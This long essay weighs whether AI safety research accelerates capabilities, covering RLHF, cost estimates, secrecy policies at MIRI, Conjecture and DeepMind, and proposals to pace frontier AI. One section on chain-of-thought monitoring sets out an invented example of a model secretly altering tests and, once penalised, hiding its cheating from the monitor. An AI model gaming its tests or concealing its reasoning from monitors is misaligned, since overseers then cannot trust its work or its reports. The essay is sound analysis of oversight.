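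Another critic thought ChatGPT had already refuted the claim about revenue. The critic argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. The critic also doubted that others would soon have done the same, claiming that the only other capability-focused laboratory to have set up RLHF was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. But DeepMind had presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

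Christiano replied that the free chat interface and a stronger underlying model, whose abilities the public hadn't yet noticed, mattered more. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and the comparisons he had seen showed modest differences between them. This is useful evidence, but other readers pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data or made other improvements.

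The critic's best counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved too badly to be a viable product and had apparently not gone through RLHF. But the claim that it had skipped RLHF was an outsider's guess. Another reader noticed that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it poorly.

Christiano and the critic turned out to disagree less than it had seemed once they exchanged numbers, and both guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by weeks rather than years. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5% of it. Christiano thought a rise of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks for the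 release, because they expected the new money to go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does, and because they saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks.

### Hidden ideas and early gains

In a reply titled *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, people at the AI company Conjecture doubted that somebody else would generally do the same work soon. Few researchers work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to the others. They also warned that if every alignment researcher dismissed a small acceleration as harmless, the accelerations would add up.

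Their main example is chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, knew about the technique a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then began training models to reason this way, which made them significantly more capable. The effect of publishing an idea therefore depends on when others would have put it to wide use, which may be long after somebody first had it. If a safety team rediscovers a hobbyist's trick and publishes it in a well-known paper, the trick may come into use two years early even though it was already known.

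A commenter doubted this history, arguing that the delay may have had almost no effect on AI progress because chain-of-thought prompting became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, and people in the laboratories had often discussed it. The authors answered that several sources had told them the AI Dungeon story, but that supports only the date of the discovery and doesn't show that earlier publicity would have sped anything up. The gap between discovery and use matters most for ideas that already work on existing models.

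The reply from Conjecture also claims that small gains early on have large effects later, because progress compounds. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that the "small" gain in its graph was worth a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. He also thought the claim was wrong for exponential growth. If capability C grows according to

dC/dt = k · C

then a sudden gain of a fraction g brings every later level of capability forward by

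ln(1 + g) / k

The time saved in this formula doesn't depend on when the gain occurs. If capability doubles every year, a 5% gain saves 26 days whether it comes now or in ten years. The gap in time stays the same even though the absolute gap in capability keeps widening.

Another commenter suggested that the claim might hold if growth were faster than exponential. Suppose the growth rate is itself proportional to capability, as it might be if AI systems do more and more of the research. A 5% gain in capability then cuts about 5% off the time left before capability becomes extremely high. That is almost a year if 20 years remain, but only five weeks if two remain. There is little evidence for choosing between these models. Someone at AI Impacts, a research group, reported that large past advances in technology seemed to leave the later percentage rate of progress unchanged, which fits the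 exponential model better. But the analysis was preliminary and used little data.

Early gains can also slow later progress. One commenter thought that making AI look a year more advanced now might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because building hardware and training people would still take time. Safety researchers would then lose a year with today's weak models and gain half a year with much stronger ones. If time with the stronger models is twice as valuable, the gain equals the loss. The commenter still thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful, but less harmful than it looked.

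### The three-factor estimate

A comment under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* estimates the cost of capability side effects from three numbers:

cost / benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, and the commenter uses 1% or 10% depending on how broadly one defines safety. B is how much safety researchers who ignore side effects speed up capability, as a fraction of how much they would speed it up by working on it directly. The commenter guesses 10%. C is the harm of speeding up capability by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, and the commenter guesses 10.

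In one month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress. If they are 10% of the field and B is 10%, they also bring AI forward by 0.01 months, or about seven hours. With C at 10, that is as bad as losing 0.1 months of safety progress. The harm is therefore 10% of the benefit, or 1% if safety researchers are only 1% of the field.

C is greater than 1 because an earlier AGI also leaves less time for everything else that reduces the danger, such as passing laws and preparing institutions. If safety research is a tenth of all the work that reduces the danger, C is 10.

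The commenter thought many people in the safety community would put B near 100%, and near 1,000% for good alignment work. With C still at 10, the cost as a share of the benefit is then:

| Safety researchers as a share of the field | B = 10% | B = 100% | B = 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

At 100% the side effects cancel the benefit. If safety researchers are 10% of the field, reversing the commenter's answer requires B above 100% or C above 100, either of which is ten times the original guess. If they are 1% of the field, B or C would have to be a hundred times the original guess. Smaller errors in both could also reverse the answer. With a 10% share, B at 35% and C at 35 would be enough. An error in A alone could not reverse it, because with the other two guesses unchanged, everyone in AI would have to be a safety researcher.

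Only the estimate of A is based on a count. If safety's 6 to 8% share of recent conference papers is a fair guide, the harm is 6 to 8% of the benefit, and B would have to exceed roughly 125 to 170% for the harm to outweigh the benefit. The share for work on catastrophic risks alone is probably lower. Nobody has measured B. The comparison between OpenAI's two models covers only one method, and it shows how much better a model became, not how much sooner others became possible. C is a judgement about what the world would do with an extra month.

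The commenter suggested two corrections, which were also guesses. First, capability research may account for less than 30% of what brings AGI closer, since better hardware and experience with products contribute too. That would reduce the harm from side effects to at most 3% of the benefit, and the commenter's own estimate was about 1%. Second, avoiding side effects holds back safety research. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the rest, which the commenter thought would be at least two to four times as bad as doing 30% less of everything. Four times can't be literally right, because it comes to more than all the safety research there is. Even at twice as bad, they would lose 60% of their output to avoid a harm equal to a few percent of the benefit.

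Soares's argument about serial time implies a much higher value of C. In his toy model, finishing the divisible work early achieves nothing and losing two years is fatal, so C has no upper limit for projects that do only divisible work. The commenter rejected his view that alignment research is serial while capability research is easy to divide, and thought he had given no real evidence for it. For anyone who accepts Soares's view, the estimate is not very reassuring.

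The same arithmetic applies to programmes that train safety researchers, some of whom go on to work on capability. Suppose the world has 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1, with safety research growing by 50% and capability research by 5%. If speed rises in proportion to numbers and C is 10, the harm still exactly cancels the benefit. If capability research is only 30% of what brings AGI closer, the harm falls to less than a third of the benefit. The programme also does better if many of the 500 added capability researchers would have entered that field anyway.

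### Harmless but useless work

The three-factor estimate assumes that safety research makes AI safer. If the research achieves only a tenth of what the researchers believe, a harm equal to 10% of the expected benefit is as large as the actual benefit. The commenter suspected that people who call a safety project harmful on balance usually just doubt that it helps. In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano likewise thought that for people making a serious effort to do good, the possibility that their work doesn't matter is typically more important than the possibility that it does harm.

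Ranking projects by their ratio of safety progress to capability progress can favour work that doesn't matter. A project with one unit of safety and no capability has an unlimited ratio, so it beats a project with ten units of safety and one of capability. It is better to subtract:

value = safety progress − X × capability progress

where X is the harm from one unit of capability progress, measured in units of safety progress. If X is 5, the larger project is worth 5 and the harmless one is worth 1. The harmless project is better only if X is above 9. Gooen and Shovelain's pass mark avoids the problem, because a project passes exactly when its safety progress minus f times its capability progress is positive. But it says only whether a project is worth doing at all. Someone who goes on to prefer the project with the highest ratio will tend to choose small, harmless ones.

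If a whole field chose its work this way, it could end up mostly studying topics that have no bearing on dangerous AI, or methods that apply only to today's designs. A serious solution to alignment may require researchers to think in detail about more powerful designs, and that kind of work could leak something important.

The usual defence of a stricter rule is that researchers are bad at judging their own side effects. According to *What just happened?*, people in AGI companies reasoned in extremely motivated ways about what would have happened without their alignment work. A researcher can easily imagine that a competitor would have published the same result within months, and nobody can check. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* warns mainly about deliberate capability work done in the name of safety. It calls for overwhelming evidence in favour of such work, because the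 work brings money and prestige and any one group can go ahead without the others' agreement. Shah answered that the alignment researchers he knew had mostly felt pressure in the other direction, from their peers and from their own discomfort at contributing to the danger. The bias probably varies a lot between workplaces and is likely to be worst where the researcher's employer sells the model.

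### Rare results with very large effects

B is an average, and a few unusual results could account for most of it. Suppose that 999 safety projects each advance capability 2% as much as an ordinary capability project does, and that one advances it 80 times as much as an ordinary capability project does. B is then 10%. With A at 10% and C at 10, each of the 999 does harm equal to 2% of its benefit, which is too little to worry about. The exceptional project does 80 times as much harm as an average safety project does good, so the reassuring average doesn't justify publishing it.

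Averages are also hard to estimate when they depend on rare cases. Someone who sampled 50 of those 1,000 projects would have a 95% chance of missing the exceptional one and so estimating B at 2%. A few famous cases such as RLHF are weak evidence about the typical project, because people remember them for their effects.

People concerned about AI safety may have had their largest effects outside safety research. They helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, which have produced a large share of recent capability progress. Christiano thought their involvement in training large language models was a stronger argument that they had done harm than their work on RLHF. Training the largest model in the world is capability work whatever the motives, so it doesn't belong in B, but it would probably be the largest item in any account of how concern about AI safety has affected the speed of AI development.

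Those early effects are a poor guide to B today. When few people took AGI seriously, one more person with a clear picture of how to build it could make a real difference to the field. Now that thousands of people are trying to build it, others will probably find the same capability idea sooner. But losing a week does more harm than it used to. Christiano was relaxed about having brought ChatGPT's wake-up call forward by a week partly because, in 2018, so little was being done each week to reduce the risk.

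## Limits on choosing, publishing and using safety research

Researchers have to choose a project, and often decide whether to publish it, before anyone can measure its side effects. They can avoid work that seems likely to advance capability, keep some results private, or restrict how developers use a safety tool. Each limit can also hold back safety, because others learn less from the research or get less use from it.

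### Choosing projects

Gooen advised starting with safety work that needs little secrecy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika advised leaving capability advances to the many people already working on them. In practice, following this advice mostly means setting some ideas aside. A researcher who thinks of a method that would help capability a lot and safety a little can work on another safety problem until someone else publishes the method. Waiting has a downside only if the idea is right, because the researcher then loses a head start on its safety use. That loss matters most when the safety use would take years to develop.

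Gooen and Shovelain also hoped that AGI researchers might overlook safety results if the two fields had separate literatures. That was more plausible in 2015 than it is now, when 6 to 8% of papers at the main machine-learning conferences are about safety.

A researcher can only choose projects this way if the side effects are predictable. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, gave two examples from mathematics of why they may not be. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The method shows how large an error can be but doesn't make any calculation faster, so a theory of alignment that resembled it would have almost no side effects. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking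 much about probability, but the theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning.

Soares thought a successful theory of alignment could turn out like either, and that nobody could easily tell what ideas an insight might lead to five or ten years later. He added that the danger is smaller if AGI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence capability research. His colleagues disagreed about how close AGI was, so he didn't want to rely on this.

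Choosing ideas by their side effects can also make researchers worse at coming up with new ones. Soares reported that he and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shied away from insights whose consequences for capability they hadn't yet worked out. Because alignment and capability are closely related, this kept them from exploring a large part of their subject, possibly including the ideas they most needed. MIRI responded by letting its researchers think about anything and restricting what they published.

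### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Staff could then discuss ideas with colleagues and leave the question of whether an idea was dangerous until somebody wanted to publish it. MIRI had already tried closed rooms and retreats, and researchers reported that they thought more freely there.

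Several of Soares's reasons for the policy had little to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and he thought few outsiders benefited. He compared the ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations. MIRI also wanted its researchers to stop worrying about how their work would look to others. So someone who thinks the capability side effects were negligible could still have a reason to support the policy.

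Soares expected keeping results private to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get less feedback from visitors and distant colleagues, and give donors less evidence that its work deserved funding. Outside researchers would lose insights they could have used, and the longer MIRI withheld a result, the less time they would have to build on it and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

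OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, welcomed the change when Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported it, partly because it would give other organisations data on what happens after such a step. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since its fundraiser at the end of 2017 and forecast that the total would most likely reach six to eight by the end of 2019. These early signs were good, but they are weak evidence about the policy's effect on recruitment because the policy was new.

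MIRI spent several years looking for something to follow its engineering-heavy research of 2017 to 2020, and by 2024 it had made policy and communications its main focus. Yudkowsky and Soares came to regard their past alignment research as a failure. Secrecy may have contributed to the failure by shutting out critics, but the problem may simply have been too hard, and MIRI's earlier public work hadn't solved it either. Outsiders can't judge between these explanations without the unpublished results, so the secrecy policy produced less of the data Clark wanted than it might have.

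### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing GPT-2's text was and whether anyone was misusing it.

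By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the danger was small, that the delay had given people time to prepare, or that misuse was hard to detect. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University had released their own model of the same size, which cost roughly $50,000 in computing to train, so OpenAI's nine-month delay kept a model of that size out of public hands for only about six months.

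OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was a safety measure, but it did little to limit capability side effects. OpenAI had published a paper explaining how the model worked and how well it performed, which was what competitors most needed to know. Withholding the model made sense against spammers, who needed the finished version, but anyone hoping to slow progress towards AGI would have withheld the paper first.

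Safety and commercial motives were harder to separate with GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and sold access to it, which brought in money and let the company cut off customers who misused the model. Because this restriction served both purposes, it doesn't by itself show which mattered more.

### Conjecture's policy

In 2022, Conjecture published its internal rules for handling information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, so that outsiders could hold it to them and other organisations could improve on them. The rules class each project as secret (open only to named people), private (open to certain groups) or public. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capability starts as secret.

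Conjecture keeps a written list of the people who know about each secret project. Staff share its details by word of mouth where possible, and tell colleagues outside the project only that they are working on something secret. One coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to everything. A private project can be made public only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, for that role. The company fires anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior managers.

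The rules even cover whether Conjecture is using, or is interested in using, a published method for training networks faster. Competitors could already read about the method but might not have noticed that it was worth trying. People at Conjecture later raised the same concern about chain-of-thought prompting.

Conjecture justified keeping secrets from its own staff with a short calculation. If each person has probability p of keeping every secret, and people leak independently, then n people keep them all with probability

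pⁿ

For 30 people, the chance that nobody leaks is 74% if p is 99%, 21% if p is 95%, and 4% if p is 90%. If p is 95% and only the five people on a project know its secret, the chance that none of them leaks it is 77%. If the 30 people are split across six such projects, the chance that nobody leaks anything is still 21%, but a single leak would expose one project instead of six.

The rules include little guidance on recognising dangerous information. They give five examples, all about training networks faster, and leave other cases to the project leader and the coordinator. The coordinator also decides whether a leak was deliberate, though another manager takes over if the coordinator is the suspect. Outsiders have to approve a proposal to publish, but not a decision to keep something secret.

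### Publication delays at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's reported motive for limiting publication in 2025 was mainly commercial. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, the company had limited publication of important advances to stay ahead of competitors. It could hold certain papers back for six months and required several approvals before releasing them. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that the six-month delay applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. A current researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing the papers on the transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use.

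The account of DeepMind's research restrictions comes from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The chief executive of Iris.ai, a start-up, objected that the restrictions would stifle innovation. For anyone worried about capability side effects, slower innovation outside DeepMind would be the main benefit of the restrictions.

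But DeepMind can use its own results during the six-month embargo. Gooen and Shovelain listed the secrecy of technology companies as a reason for hope, because unpublished AI research doesn't reach everyone else. That is reassuring only if the company keeping the research secret isn't the one that builds AGI. An embargo may even speed up a leading AI company's progress, if a longer lead brings in more revenue.

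What a company withholds is some evidence of its motive. A company that feared faster AI progress would withhold capability results, hesitate to use them itself, and give away methods that only make models safer. One protecting its profits would withhold whatever helps its competitors, possibly including a safety method that makes products more reliable. Other companies would then keep selling less reliable products for another six months.

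### How long secrets last

Yudkowsky considered a much larger closed project in the 2013 discussion of economic growth. He would consider trusting a government to run something like the Manhattan Project if it had shown that it understood the dangers of AI and wanted a good outcome for humanity. Thousands of researchers would work on friendly AI under enforced secrecy, as government cryptographers do. They couldn't speed up steps that have to happen in order, but they could divide the rest among themselves without giving outsiders the means to build an unfriendly AI. He usually regarded such a project as politically impossible.

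Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of a discussion between MIRI and several critics. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, said that one real disagreement was whether people could do most of the work in public, since somebody would use knowledge of friendly AI to build AGI. Yudkowsky guessed that only 10% of the work concerned the AI's goals and that the other 90% was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. He therefore had reason to want a closed project, because publishing everything would give away most of an AGI.

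Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the problem was far too hard for one small team. He wanted a large and varied academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky replied that he would be more enthusiastic if he could see how everybody could learn to build a friendly AI without anybody knowing how to build an AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky expected people to cooperate once they recognised the danger, as he thought they had with some earlier technologies, and suggested looking at the historical cases. Openness and secrecy each depend on people behaving well, and the two men disagreed partly about which kind of good behaviour was less likely.

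Extending Conjecture's calculation shows how hard it would be to keep such a large project closed. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking the main secret in any year, a group of 30 has an even chance of keeping it for about two years and four months. Gooen guessed that such a secret could last 20 years at most. For 1,000 people to have an even chance of keeping it that long, each person's yearly chance of leaking it would have to be about one in 29,000.

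Leaks aren't really independent, and good security can divide a secret so that few people know all of it. But outsiders may make the same discovery, and internal security can't prevent that. The Manhattan Project kept the bomb from the public for about three years, but Soviet spies still obtained its design. Secrecy therefore seems better suited to gaining a few years than to protecting a method indefinitely. Whether that is enough time depends on how close the safety research is to completion.

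### What secrecy costs

The harshest account of secrecy among safety researchers is *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023). ("Infohazard" is short for "information hazard".) Beren, who had worked at Conjecture, at first favoured secrecy but came to oppose it in all but exceptional cases. He doesn't name any organisation or count cases, so the post isn't a record of how Conjecture's policy worked.

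Beren had often heard of a supposedly dangerous secret idea and, once told what it was, found that it had been in the public literature for years with very mixed results. People who think an idea is dangerous don't plan to pursue it, so they seldom search thoroughly for earlier work. They also seldom test it, because testing would be capability research. And an idea that seems new may have failed already, since academics rarely publish failures. As a result, dangerous ideas look easier to find than they are.

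The lack of criticism also has social effects. A person who claims to hold a dangerous secret looks clever and responsible, and nobody can refute the claim. Access to secrets becomes a mark of rank. Beren warns that a manager could also cite secret reasons to avoid questions, or use the rules to stop employees from discussing misconduct with each other. Conjecture's rules tried to limit the coordinator's power by applying the same penalties to senior managers, but employees would still need to know enough to complain.

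A common remedy for the lack of criticism of secret work is to show it to a small group of trusted experts. Beren thinks such a group would soon have too much to review, and that most of the insights alignment needs will come from people outside it. If advances in machine learning after 2012 had been shared only with people who were already experts then, most of the people who went on to improve the field could never have entered it. This is a strong argument for publishing safety research. But secrecy can slow capability research in the same way, which is what supporters of secrecy want.

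Beren would accept secrecy only with strong evidence that an idea advances capability more than a typical paper at a major conference, works on real systems at scale, isn't already reasonably well known, and has no particular use for safety. Under Conjecture's rules, a project starts as secret if it could conceivably advance capability, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to publish. Beren's standard is hard to apply because a safety team would have to run large capability experiments to prove that an idea was dangerous. It would also let a team publish something that greatly advanced capability if it had some use for safety.

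The better default depends on what share of withheld ideas are dangerous. If one in 100 is, and nobody can tell which, withholding them all is worthwhile only if publishing the dangerous one would do more than 100 times as much harm as withholding an average idea. Beren's experience suggests that the share is low. Researchers could easily raise it by checking whether an idea is already public before withholding it. Secrecy achieves little for an idea that anyone in the field could look up, though Conjecture worries that publishing could draw attention to it.

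### Keeping a model's reasoning out of its reward

A safety tool can do less harm, or stay useful for longer, if developers publish it but agree not to use it for certain purposes. The main current example concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. People or other AI systems can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is being deceptive.

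Developers may also be tempted to use a model's reasoning in training. Feedback on each step can make the model better at mathematics, and a developer could penalize reasoning that mentions something bad. But a model trained this way may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. OpenAI says that it has shown this can happen, and that it therefore has a policy against directly grading the reasoning when it trains reasoning models.

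An invented example shows how the problem arises. A model gets a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests. When it tries to write a correct program it succeeds 60% of the time, but when it secretly alters the tests it always passes. It usually writes down its plan to cheat, so a monitor catches it. The developer then subtracts 2 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating:

| What the model does | Average reward, reasoning not graded | Average reward, reasoning graded |
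|---|---|---|
| Tries to write a correct program | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | −1 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

If training penalizes a model for cheating that a monitor detects, the model's best strategy is to cheat without revealing its plans. The monitor then detects less cheating, but the model may cheat as much as before. It would be safer to use the monitor's warnings to find the fault and then prevent the model from altering the tests. This still carries some risk, because a developer who keeps changing the training until the warnings stop may also end up with a model that hides its plans.

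Developers who follow the rule give up feedback that could make the model reason better. Keeping models easy to monitor can also require more computation. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computation to run, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". However, OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning at the current scale didn't seem to make models much harder to monitor, so developers may not have to give it up to keep the reasoning informative.

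In 2026, OpenAI used a new automated check and found that it had accidentally broken the rule by grading the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The graders were language models that read records of a model's work and gave scores that affected its reward. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, though discussions with OpenAI staff had informed the review.

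This kind of limit avoids much of the harm of secrecy, because other companies can adopt the monitoring method and outsiders can criticise it. But OpenAI's policy binds only OpenAI. Another company could train on its model's reasoning to improve the model, and this might make the reasoning look better behaved to customers. OpenAI broke its own rule without noticing, so a company's promise to follow the same rule is weak evidence that it does, unless somebody also checks the training runs.

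## Limits on capability research itself

If safety researchers avoided every capability side effect, AI would still advance almost as fast, because most capability progress comes from other people's work. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, that safety work is 7% of AI research (about its share of recent conference papers), and that it adds a tenth as much to capability per paper as other research does. Removing all its side effects would delay AGI by about four weeks. Even if safety work added as much per paper as other research, the delay would be only about nine months.

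The rest of the field is also speeding up. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks as they had been a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the increase came from AI assistance. Restraint by safety researchers can't offset a speedup that large.

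Companies could slow their own research, but competition makes this difficult. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

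A country that pauses alone also risks letting its competitors catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a joint pause by the US and China, without global enforcement, would probably gain a couple of years.

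### Amodei's outline for a law

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances, without necessarily halting it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. He expected policymakers to choose a flawed version unless somebody worked out the mechanisms first.

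The most prominent attempt came on 30 November from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but outlined a law with five elements. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Outside evaluators would work in each company with roughly an employee's access. A speed limit would restrict the use of new models in AI research. Finally, the government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

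Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. The newsletter thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that the first three elements would have much force. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. The newsletter also says that companies have given evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

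It is unclear whether such a law could pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones.

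### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a required delay between finishing a new model and using it to build more capable ones. Amodei suggests an initial 60 to 90 days for frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and would let an agency extend this substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding.

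Anthropic is trying out a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the effects of waiting with its own model of how AI speeds up AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 1 December 2026) reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4.

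These figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly better models, so it would probably achieve less.

The wait delays the later milestone by more because it applies to each generation of models. If a company builds three models in a row and needs each one's help to start the next, a two-month wait delays the second model by two months and the third by four. In reality, people and older models continue the research during each wait, so the delays add up more slowly. Lifland estimates that each day of waiting delays the automation of white-collar work by a little under two days.

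Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) recommend a longer wait than Amodei does. In *How to pace the US frontier*, they suggest that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. They think the rule would also delay the point at which the models doing the research are capable enough to sabotage it or to give the next model their own goals.

Nobody can check a waiting period from outside the company. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the speed limit Amodei proposed in September with the nuclear arms treaties he modelled it on. A satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. An inspector would need records of which model each researcher used, and for what.

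Even with good records, a company could exploit the rule's definitions. If the law counted a 10% improvement as significant, eight successive improvements of 9% would nearly double a model's capability without triggering a wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

The exemption for safety work is harder to fix. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. Even a company acting in good faith could use its newest model to develop a safety technique that, like RLHF, also makes models more capable. The wait would then not limit the capability side effects of the research it exempts.

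### Why delaying one training run achieves so little

Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, by at least six weeks. Lifland's median estimate is that this postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is small because staff can still run experiments and improve existing models, and the delayed run will use whatever they discover in the meantime. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, six weeks of further research would let Anthropic get about 14% more out of the same computing power.

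The company mostly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that help would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), the loss is 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. By the same reasoning, a single 14-day wait for this model would set research back by less than a day. Waiting periods have a larger effect in Lifland's estimates because they also apply to later models, which will do much more of the research.

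Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", since US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He may well be right about the commercial cost, because customers who have to wait six weeks for the new model may go elsewhere. But a delay can be expensive for one company without slowing the field much, particularly if its rivals don't delay too.

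### Research compute caps

A research compute cap limits the computing power a company may use for AI research and development. Supporters want the rest used to run finished models for customers or to do safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company reduces the share of its computing power devoted to capability research from 64% to 19% and increases the share devoted to serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid, self-reinforcing stage of AI progress by a year.

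A cap affects the whole research process, so it should slow progress much more than postponing one run would. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* counts three uses of research computing power: experiments, automated researchers and the final training of frontier models. It estimates that with a tenth as much computing power for each, progress during takeoff would be about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, a cut from 64% to 15% would make progress about three times slower.

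*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler model, in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. The model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power. It therefore excludes the possibility that software keeps improving itself rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, in which case a cap would achieve less.

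#### Checking a cap

A limit on computing power is easier to verify than most other limits a company might promise. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can restrict, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Few companies have enough chips to need checking. Similar reasoning led to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

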